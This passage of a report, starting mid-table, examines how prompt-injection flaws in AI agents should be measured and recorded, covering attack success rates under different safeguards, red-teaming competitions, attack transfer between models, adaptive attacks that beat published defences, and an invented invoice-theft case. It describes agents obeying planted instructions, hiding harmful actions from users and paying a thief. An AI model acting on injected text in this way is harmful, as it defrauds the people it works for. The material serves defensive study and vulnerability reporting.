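| Opus 4.8 (July) | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 (July) | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 (July) | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 9.26% → 2.05% | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |

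In coding and computer use, where the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Together they reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from nearly a third of attempts to one in 1,290, with no change to the model. A record that gave only the model's name could therefore misstate the attack success rate by a factor of about 400.

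Comparisons between surfaces are less reliable. In coding and computer use, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, Shade, made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. Mythos 5 may have done badly in the browser because those attacks were better rather than because browsers are more dangerous.

Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 in computer use but worse in the browser, and Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested both again in September. Differences in the attacks can't easily explain this reversal. A company choosing between the models would need to know whether its agent will work in the browser or through computer use.

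Safeguards also help much more in some settings than in others. Probes cut Opus 4.8's attack success rate by 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. VentureBeat reports that no attack on the earlier Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. In computer use, an attacker with 200 attempts still got through 57.1% of the time with safeguards on.

Even the thinking setting can change how often attacks succeed. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in coding with thinking on (7.03%, against 17.44% with it off) but more often in the browser (31.5%, against 17.8%). Testers can get this setting wrong. Gray Swan found that its runs of newer Claude models "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default in Anthropic's API had changed. In July, Anthropic had listed the attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking as 0.39%. The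 corrected figure in September was 3.57%, though other parts of the test had also changed.

In an older set of browser tests, Anthropic varied both the model and the safeguards. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
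| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 cut the rate by about two fifths. Replacing the old safeguards with the improved ones cut it by about four fifths for every model. But a safeguard's effect can vary between models. In the July coding tests, the probes that cut Opus 4.8's rate by 70% cut Mythos 5's by only 9%. A buyer therefore can't reliably multiply a model's rate without safeguards from one record by a safeguard's effect from another, so somebody has to test the two together.

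### When a different model answers

Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 9.26% in coding, compared with 0.56% for Opus 5, mostly reflects attacks on an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 comes with a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when it triggers, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests in this test that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

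A stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without probes and 12.80% with them. Without probes, every success again came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 attacks that reached Fable 5.1 succeeded.

This evidence for Fable 5.1 is weaker than it looks, because the classifier decided which model received each request and may have sent Fable 5.1 the milder attacks. In a separate benchmark that Gray Swan ran, there was almost no gap. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that fell back to another model and in four of the 5,471 that didn't.

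This case is hard to record against a model. Listing the 9.26% rate under Fable 5.1 would attribute it to the wrong model. Opus 4.8 is the right one, but a customer who had asked for Fable 5.1 would have no reason to read its entry. The routing is part of the deployment, and in this test a safeguard against one kind of misuse left the system more open to another.

The fallback probably also explains why Opus 5's own coding rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Anthropic had started including fallbacks in these tests, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. A customer who compared the two cards without reading about the fallback could conclude that Opus 5 had become worse.

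Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### The same deployments with different models

To find out how much the model matters, testers have to keep the deployment fixed and swap the model. Gray Swan has run two public competitions that did this on a large scale.

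*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming competition, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, each with its own system prompt, tools and rules. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. All the models failed repeatedly, across all the deployments.

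That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. Zou and colleagues also give rates per user session, which are higher, presumably because one session could include many attempts. Direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1%.

The organisers then took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the others. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and attacks that beat the more resistant models usually beat the weaker ones too. This supports the idea that the flaw is in the models, since the deployment stayed the same.

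The organisers tried a single attack template across the scenarios, changing only the harmful task it asked for. It worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The same attack on the same model therefore worked in some deployments and failed in others. The scenarios had different goals as well as different tools, so these results don't show which part of a deployment stopped the attack.

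The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was closer to the invoice case, because attackers could only plant text in material the agent would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. There were 41 scenarios, but the results by model exclude four from a pilot round. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its reply to the user.

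Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Success rates varied less by type of agent, from 4.82% for agents that used tools to 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding.

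So the models differed by a factor of 17 and the types of agent by a factor of less than two. But how much the model seems to matter depends on how much the testers let everything else vary. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters, which removed an important way for deployments to differ and biased the comparison towards finding the flaw in the model. Anthropic's tests have the opposite bias, because they cover one developer's models and switch strong safeguards on and off.

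The models' weaknesses also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in computer use, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% in tool use. A model-specific difference like this could justify a record under NVIDIA's own test.

### Which attacks carry over

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Many attacks carried over, but more in some directions than in others, which suggests that the models share some flaws but not all. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

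Weaker models seem to have most of the strong models' weaknesses and many more of their own. A flaw in the most resistant model therefore deserves the widest warning. But the organisers share with each developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and they give the full set only to the British and American government institutes. Google would not receive the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, although these are the most likely to work on Gemini.

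The transfer rates may be misleading. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which makes attacks look more portable than they are. Each attack ran only once per model, so luck affects individual results, and many attacks failed on a second run against the same model they had worked on before. The collection also contains only attacks that had worked at least once, so an untested email would succeed much less often.

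Selection bias is a bigger problem for the most striking example in the Arena, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The group shows that one attack can work across many scenarios and models, but because Dziemian and colleagues found it by searching among successful attacks, it doesn't show how often the attack failed.

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from the attacks in its competitions that carry over best. Anthropic's September card gives results for 1,804 of them. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. For most of the other models, it is between 24% and 53%. The test conditions differed, since Anthropic's models had its standard classifiers and the other developers' models may have had extra safeguards.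 But that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, and a company choosing a model for its agent would want to know about it.

Opus 5 had scored 2.0% on the July version of this benchmark, which had fewer attacks and scenarios. A record that includes such a score should therefore also include the benchmark version.

These figures don't measure how often real attacks occur. The competitions paid volunteers to break agents, and in the Arena the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a thief who emails an invoice usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

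### Agents that handle money and records

Several scenarios in the 2025 competition resemble the work of the invoice agent or the clinic's agent. In one, a medical clerk agent could access 100 patients' records but was allowed to look up only the current user, and attackers tried to get another patient's data. In another, a sales agent was supposed to charge no more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and attackers had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. In a third, the attacker controlled the description of a local event and tried to make a calendar assistant delete all the user's appointments for 2025.

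The calendar assistant is most like the invoice agent, because a stranger's text leads the agent to misuse a tool it is allowed to use. It belongs to a category that Zou and colleagues call prohibited actions. In that category, indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. An accounts department that restricts who may talk to its agent, but not what the agent reads, is still exposed to the more successful kind of attack.

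The number of successful attempts in the insulin scenario also depends on how success is defined. An attempt was supposed to count only if the agent knowingly overcharged, but the automated judges accepted some in which a participant had convinced the agent that the price was legal. Zou and colleagues count these as judging errors. The hospital would have overpaid whether or not the agent knew it was overcharging, so someone recording losses would want to include these attempts.

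The Arena included tool-using agents in finance, healthcare and online shopping. In one scenario, planted text in a marketing email leads an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 4.82% rate for tool use covers scenarios like this one, as well as home automation and software development, so it is not a rate for payments.

The measured rate would probably also be too low for an invoice agent whose messages nobody reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of these weren't counted as successes because the agent's reply showed some sign of the attack. At the invoice company, that reply would go unread in a log and the payment would still go through. But the company's attacker would know much less about the agent than the participants did, so the true rate could be higher or lower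 than the measured one.

Gray Swan's current benchmark includes attempts to cause unintended financial transactions, mixed with other harms. For Fable 5.1, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 0.0% in tool use and 4.1% in computer use. A company whose agent pays through a dedicated payment tool may therefore be safer than one whose agent clicks through the bank's website, even if both use the same model. The tool-use and computer-use scenarios differ, so these results don't prove that either arrangement is better, but they are a reason to test both.

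OpenAI's workplace trial of a confirmation policy is still the clearest evidence about payments with the model held constant, but it mostly tested carelessness. A comparable test for theft would send the same poisoned invoices to several models, each with several combinations of tools and safeguards, including a clerk who phones suppliers.

### Where to attach the record

Both predictions hold, so a record that covers only the model or only the deployment will leave out information that users need. A model-only record would be the same for an agent with a 31.5% failure rate and one with a 0.08% rate. If the record covers only the deployment, nobody learns from it that the same attack works on other companies' agents.

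It seems best to give the model one entry and link it to a separate entry for each deployment. The model's entry would describe the attack in general terms and give success rates for a few standard set-ups, so that buyers could compare models. Each deployment's entry would list its tools, permissions and safeguards, and give the attack's success rate as measured on that combination. Severity belongs mainly in the deployment's entry, because it depends on the deploying company's own checks. This is also consistent with NVIDIA's point that the application can often block the harm.

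Rerunning the attack elsewhere would help people decide which entries to create:

| Where the attack still works | Where the record belongs |
|---|---|
| Only in the deployment where someone found it | That deployment's entry |
| In several deployments of one model, but not with other models | The model's entry, with links from the deployments |
| With several developers' models | An entry for the class of attack, with links from each model's entry |
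| Only when a request falls back to an older model | The older model's entry, with a link from the deployment that uses the fallback |

Each rerun needs many attempts, and an outsider who finds a flaw in one product may have no access to the others. The model's provider is better placed to rerun the attack, because it can test its model in several typical set-ups and can tell which model answered.

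Linked entries take more work to maintain than a single record. Most companies also won't publish a description of how their payments agent works, but they don't have to. The links should run from the deployment to the model, as in an SBOM, so a company can keep its own entry private and still see when the model's public entry changes. The provider doesn't need to know who its customers' suppliers are or what their agents may do.

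This works only if the company knows which model it is using. A customer of Fable 5.1 whose requests mostly went to Opus 4.8 would have linked its deployment to the wrong entry. Providers would therefore have to tell customers in each response which model produced it.

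## Which versions are affected, and when is a model flaw fixed?

A company that links its invoice agent to a model's entry needs to know whether the flaw affects the version it uses and whether a later version is free of it. For the React bug, a short list of version numbers was enough.

The CVE Program's record format lets a supplier mark versions as affected, unaffected or unknown. The supplier can list single versions or ranges, and can mark where in a range the status changes. Unlisted versions default to "unknown" unless the supplier chooses another status. Ranges work only if software can determine which of two versions comes first.

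Three things make it hard to list a model's affected versions. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. One base model can have many fine-tuned descendants that form a family tree instead of a numbered sequence. And a lower attack success rate against a new version may only mean that the old attacks have stopped working.

### Changes behind a fixed name

Providers often offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the provider currently serves, while a snapshot name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" should always point to the same version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of bad habits in programs that use language models, lists relying on an alias as one of them, because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind it can change without notice. The recommended practice is to use a snapshot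 and record its name with each run.

Customers still have to trust that the snapshot stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check. The method sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so a statistical test compares the averages from two periods. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

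They monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) from ten providers for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. The method doesn't identify the cause of a change, so some may have been harmless, such as a move to different chips.

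The check needs token probabilities, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by finding prompts for which two candidates for the reply's first token are almost equally likely. Even a slight change to the model alters those probabilities, which shifts the mix of replies. The researchers found such prompts easily on most of the endpoints they tested.

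Sometimes even the provider doesn't know that its service has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A version number would be of little use in a record of such a fault, because most requests to that version were unaffected. The record would need dates and, ideally, the share of requests affected.

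A change detector can only show the invoice company that the last test may no longer apply, not whether its model has become easier to attack.

### Flagged models and their descendants

Developers often fine-tune a downloadable model, which means training it further on their own data, and publish the result under a new name. The base model's entry doesn't show whether these fine-tuned models have the same flaw.

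In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced how far flagged models spread. They started with all 16,977 models listed as of January 2026 in Insights DB, Protect AI's database of security scans of Hugging Face models. They then searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub and in Spaces, which are applications hosted on Hugging Face. They also used Hugging Face's metadata to find fine-tuned descendants.

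| Where flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and developers use the most-referenced model mainly for automated software tests. But the search missed model names that programs assemble as they run, and the count of descendants depends on developers declaring which model they started from. Nguyen and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound.

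"Vulnerable" has a narrow meaning in this study. The scans look for three kinds of threat:

1. Unsafe files, which can run hidden code when a program loads the model. Python's pickle format allows this.
2. Unsafe operations inside the model file, which run when somebody uses the model.
3. Architectural backdoors, which are hidden changes to the model's structure that manipulate its output when a trigger appears in the input.

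Only the backdoors are flaws of behaviour, and somebody built those into the model. The list doesn't include a tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's email. Nguyen and colleagues also examined in detail how programs use 289 of the flagged models. Of these, 237 had unsafe files, 59 had unsafe operations, some had both, and none had a backdoor. The study is therefore good evidence about the spread of dangerous files, but it doesn't measure how many models are prone to prompt injection or how often descendants inherit that weakness.

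Flaws in a model's file and flaws in its behaviour also need different fixes. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, has 24 descendants. Four of them have moved to SafeTensors, a safer file format, and the rest kept the old one. Anyone can confirm that fix by looking at the file, but changing the format wouldn't fix a flaw in behaviour. Fine-tuning could make such a flaw better or worse, so each descendant needs its own test. Until a descendant is tested, its status should be "unknown", the CVE format's default.

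### When only the old attacks have stopped working

Tests published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are an early example of a misleading improvement. CAISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which newer models have since replaced. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time.

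CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, including the bank, although the testers had not designed them for those. Anyone who had relied on the first result might have recorded the flaw as largely fixed.

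CAISI also measured the effect of repeated tries on five harmful tasks, which included running a malicious script and emailing a login code to a stranger. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. A model version could therefore pass or fail the same threshold depending on how many tries the testers allowed.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google, 2025) offers one explanation for such results. Developers train a new version on attacks that beat the old one, but that version may not learn to resist unfamiliar attacks, even in the same scenario.

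Defences that developers add to a model can mislead in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Automated attacks that repeatedly generated prompts, scored the results and revised the most promising versions succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

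Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which someone sending fake invoices may not have. But *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that uses only a few queries and feedback on whether each attack worked, also raised attack success rates against many defences that had looked strong.

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models resisted more than 99% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competition. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) therefore built a stronger attacker at Google DeepMind, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes and made as many as 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models they attacked, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%.

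The swarm that produced those results also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario. The target was the same each time, so a flaw that looks fixed can reappear when attackers get better tools, even if the model hasn't changed. The attackers only tried to trigger harmless, irrelevant actions, and Google had switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures are not rates of theft.

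### What a failed attack proves

Rerunning old attacks is still useful. Dziemian and colleagues ran their fixed collection of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the original competition, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro resisted these attacks better, but the comparison favours it because participants had written some of them to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to beat Gemini 3 Pro.

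An attack that has worked once may fail the next time, even on the same model, so testers should run each old attack several times before deciding that it no longer works.

An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, tested an automated adaptive attacker that made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A tester who gets this result could try the same attacker on a model with a known weakness. If it fails there too, its failure against the new version is not evidence that the flaw is fixed.

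### Trying the four VEX statuses

Nguyen and colleagues want machine-readable vulnerability records for models, comparable to the VEX statements that suppliers issue for ordinary software. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses. The table applies them to the invoice agent's tendency to change bank details when an email tells it to:

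| Status | Meaning in VEX | Does it fit the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | The author recommends action | Yes, if attacks sometimes succeed and no firm control blocks the change |
| Not affected | No action is necessary | Only if something outside the model reliably blocks the change |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Yes for a repaired control, but doubtful for a retrained model |
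| Under investigation | The author doesn't yet know | Yes at first, but the investigation may never end |

"Affected" is the easiest status to apply. The author must also recommend an action, which for the invoice agent could be having a clerk confirm every change of bank details. The status doesn't distinguish an agent that fails 30% of the time from one that fails 0.1%, so the statement would also need to include the attack success rate.

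An author who declares a product "not affected" must explain why, and can choose from five standard justifications. Three are that the vulnerable code is absent, that it never runs, or that an attacker can't control it. These make little sense when there is no faulty code. A fourth, that the component is not present, works if the flaw is specific to one model and the agent is built on another.

The remaining justification is that the product has built-in protections. They must completely prevent exploitation by known routes, and attackers must be unable to subvert them or users to disable them. An email filter that misses one poisoned invoice in 200 doesn't meet this standard. Payment software that lets only a clerk change bank details might meet it, unless the customer can turn that restriction off. If the restriction qualifies, the vendor could list the model as affected and its own agent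 as unaffected.

Some evidence suggests that controls outside the model deserve this status more than the model's own resistance does. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was application code that checked each reply before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, finding a known secret in a reply is easier than recognising a fraudulent payment. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also cautions that defences outside the model, too, have mostly been tested against fixed attacks and still lack systematic independent tests against adaptive ones.

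"Fixed" is an accurate word for a repair to the application, such as closing a way around a consent gate. After retraining a model, a provider can show that certain attacks now rarely work, but not that the model has lost the tendency that made them work. It would be more accurate for the provider to name those attacks and claim a fix only for them.

The status "under investigation" is meant to be temporary, and CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) says readers can expect an update in a later release. But a provider could leave a general weakness under investigation for years, because there is always another attack to try. A deadline would prevent this. If the provider can't support another status by then, the product should count as affected.

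VEX already has some features that suit models. Every statement must include the dates it was first issued and last updated, and it can identify a product by hash, version or date range. A statement about a hosted model could therefore cover whatever the provider served under a given name in September. But VEX doesn't require a test date, an attack success rate or an expiry date.

A proposed extension, AIVEX, would not add them either. According to SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model*, its fields describe the model's origin, how attackers can reach it, its safety role and its life cycle stage, which would help a company decide which flaw to deal with first. The CycloneDX working group is considering the proposal. The extra fields would help only if suppliers fill them in, and OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026) finds that adoption of VEX is inconsistent even for ordinary software.

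### A threshold, an expiry date or a new test

There are at least three ways to make "fixed" more meaningful for a model:

| Remedy | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold and a dated test | Gives readers a specific result to check | Anything that happens after the test |
| An expiry date | Limits the damage from better attacks and unnoticed changes | Changes that occur before the date |
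| A retest after every change of model, prompt or tool | Catches the effects of known changes quickly | Unannounced changes and better attackers |

The vendor of the invoice agent might set a threshold and call the flaw fixed if a specified adaptive attacker succeeds in less than 1% of attempts. About 300 independent attempts with no successes would support that claim. With one success, the vendor would need about 475 attempts, and with two, about 630. The vendor should choose the threshold and the attacker before the test, or it could keep adjusting them until the agent passed. Even a fair result gradually goes out of date, so a pass on 1 October may be worthless a year later.

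An expiry date deals with that problem, but any particular period is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a result is valid for 90 days. If changes happen at random, an endpoint that changes 2.2 times a year, the rate at Fireworks, has a 42% chance of changing at least once in that time. At the Chutes rate of 0.8 changes a year, the chance is 18%. Many of these changes won't affect security, but the company can't know which ones do without testing.

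Retesting after each change can catch a fix that the change has undone. *AutoDojo*'s results suggest that defences work best when the user's request specifies exactly what the agent should do, and that attacks succeed much more often when the request leaves details to material an attacker can influence. An instruction to pay one invoice to the account on file is therefore probably safer than one to deal with whatever is in the mailbox. An administrator who replaces the first instruction with the second could undo a fix without changing the model. But a company that retests only after changes won't notice that attackers have improved.

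It seems best to combine the three. A "fixed" status would state its threshold and test date. After about three months, or sooner if somebody changed the model, prompt, tools or permissions, it would return to "under investigation" until a new test. Dziemian and colleagues hope to run new competitions every quarter, which could supply fresh attacks at about the right pace.

Most companies could not afford a full adaptive test after every prompt edit. They could instead rerun a few dozen old attacks several times each after a change, and use the adaptive attacker only in the quarterly test. If an old attack works again, the agent is affected and the company should act at once. If none works, the company has only ruled out the return of those attacks, so passing should not extend the expiry date.

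The invoice company can avoid much of this work if its payment software lets only a clerk change bank details, because a new model or a more cleverly written email shouldn't affect that control. The company needs to retest the control only when somebody changes the software or the agent's permissions.

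## A worked record for an agent that pays invoices

One way to test the five views together is to fill in the paperwork for a single theft. Every name, date and amount in the case is invented.

Alder, a furniture maker, has built an accounts-payable agent on Modelco 4, a model it rents from Modelco. On 1 October 2026 Alder tests the agent with 1,000 poisoned emails. Twelve succeed, and Alder decides to accept the risk. On 3 November an invoice arrives with an instruction hidden in it, and the agent follows it, replacing a hinge supplier's bank details with a thief's. On 9 November the agent pays the supplier's next genuine invoice, for €18,400, into the thief's account. The supplier asks for its money on 24 November.

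Four linked entries cover the case. BOM-1 is Alder's inventory, FLAW-1 is Modelco's public record of the flaw in its model, DEP-1 is Alder's record of its deployment, and INC-1 is Alder's report of the theft. There is no CVE for the application, the record NVIDIA prefers, because Alder never released its agent.

### The formats as they stand

The current CVE format appears to be the CVE Program's *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0*, in use since 29 October 2025. In *6.0.0 Planning*, the GitHub user alilleybrinker urged the group that maintains the format to release a tidier version 6.0.0 by early 2026, but there is no sign of it yet.

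A CVE record has one section from the CNA that assigned the number, and other approved organisations can add their own. According to the CVE Program, the CNA must supply a product, a version, a type of problem, a description and a reference. It may add the configurations an attack requires, workarounds, known exploits and a timeline. It can also create fields whose names begin with "x_", but since version 5.2.0 it can't put new fields inside the entry for an affected product. A system prompt would therefore have to go elsewhere in the record, not beside the model's version.

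The latest stable versions of the inventory formats seem to be CycloneDX 1.7 and SPDX 3.0.1. The SPDX project has also issued a release candidate of version 3.1 for testing and warns that some features may change.

Longpre and colleagues built the FLARE-AI form around six required fields: the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Its reports are not formatted for regulators. For the AI Act, the comparison uses the contents that the EU's code of practice prescribes for serious-incident reports. Modelco, not Alder, would have to file such a report, and only if the theft counted as a serious incident and Modelco 4 were among the most powerful models.

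In the tables, "Yes" means the format has a suitable field. "Partly" means the information fits only in a broader field, as free text or custom data. "No" means the format would need a new field, because free text would not be enough.

### The inventory entry

| BOM-1 | Value | CycloneDX or SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 October 2026 | Yes |
| Model | Modelco 4, snapshot of 10 September 2026 | Yes |
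| Hash of the weights | Unknown | Yes |
| Other software | Mailbox connector 2.1, email filter 5.0, payment tool 3.4 | Yes |
| System prompt | Version 7, with its hash | Partly, as a file |
| Known flaw in the model | FLAW-1 | Yes |
| Deployment record | DEP-1 | Partly, as a general link to an outside document |

BOM-1 is the easiest entry to write because software inventories already had most of its fields. Alder can record the prompt's version and hash without revealing its text.

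BOM-1 is a list of parts, so it includes the agent's payment tool but not the agent's permission to use that tool without asking anyone.

### The model flaw record

Modelco has run its own test of the model, with standard office tools and no email filter.

| FLAW-1 | Value | CVE format | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected version | Modelco 4, snapshot of 10 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Other versions | Unknown | Yes | Partly |
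| Behaviour | Sometimes obeys instructions in documents it reads | Yes | Yes |
| Type of weakness | Indirect prompt injection | Yes | Yes |
| Modelco's test result | 60 successes in 2,000 attempts | Partly | Yes |
| Advice | Have a person confirm changes to payment details | Yes | Partly |
| Working attack texts | Held by Modelco | Partly | Yes |
| Affected deployments | Not listed | Partly | No |

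The CVE format could therefore hold most of FLAW-1. A CNA might still not assign it a CVE number, because people disagree about what those numbers are for.

A CVE record can hold the test result as a non-standard metric, with a name, a block of data and a description of the scenario it applies to. Modelco could call the metric "attack success rate", enter 60 and 2,000, and describe the scenario as "office tools, no filter". But another provider might count successes differently under the same name, and software could not detect the difference.

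*RFD for Assertion Framework*, a proposal by Jay Jacobs, would address this problem. An organisation that wanted to add a kind of data would first have to publish a versioned definition of its fields and permitted values, so that software could check each entry. A shared definition of an attack success rate could require the number of attempts and a description of the attacker. Another contributor doubted that most readers of CVE records would benefit, and wondered whether adding fields for remedies would be a better use of time. Jacobs replied that every new field makes work for everyone who writes, stores or reads the records. This seems right for AI flaws, since the details worth recording are still changing and each would otherwise need its own revision of the format. The proposal was still open in February 2026, and Jacobs agreed that it would need a major new version.

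### The deployment record

None of these formats is designed for an entry like DEP-1, so the last column gives the closest fit in any of them.

| DEP-1 | Value | Closest existing place |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | BOM-1 | No |
| Model flaw | FLAW-1 | Partly, as a reference in a CVE record |
| Permissions | Reads the mailbox, edits supplier records, pays invoices of any size | Partly, as a configuration in a CVE record |
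| Safeguards | Email filter on, no confirmation of new bank details | Partly, in the same field |
| Test result | 12 successes in 1,000 attempts (1.2%; 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%) | Yes, in FLARE-AI's optional field for statistics |
| Test method | 1,000 different emails, each sent once; success means changed bank details in a test database | Partly, in FLARE-AI's steps to reproduce |
| Test date | 1 October 2026 | Partly, in a CVE record's timeline |
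| Retest | By 30 December 2026, or after any change of model, prompt, tool, permission or safeguard | No |
| Status | Affected | Yes, in VEX or a CVE record |

The formats are least suited to this entry, which is also the one that could have prevented the theft. Anyone who read the permissions, the missing confirmation and the 12 successes together could see that a thief who sent enough emails would probably get paid. Alder can borrow the CVE fields for a private document, but no outside software will be designed to look for an agent's permissions there.

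The retest conditions need their own field because they are meant to trigger a retest. If Alder writes them in a paragraph, somebody has to remember to read it when Modelco changes the model.

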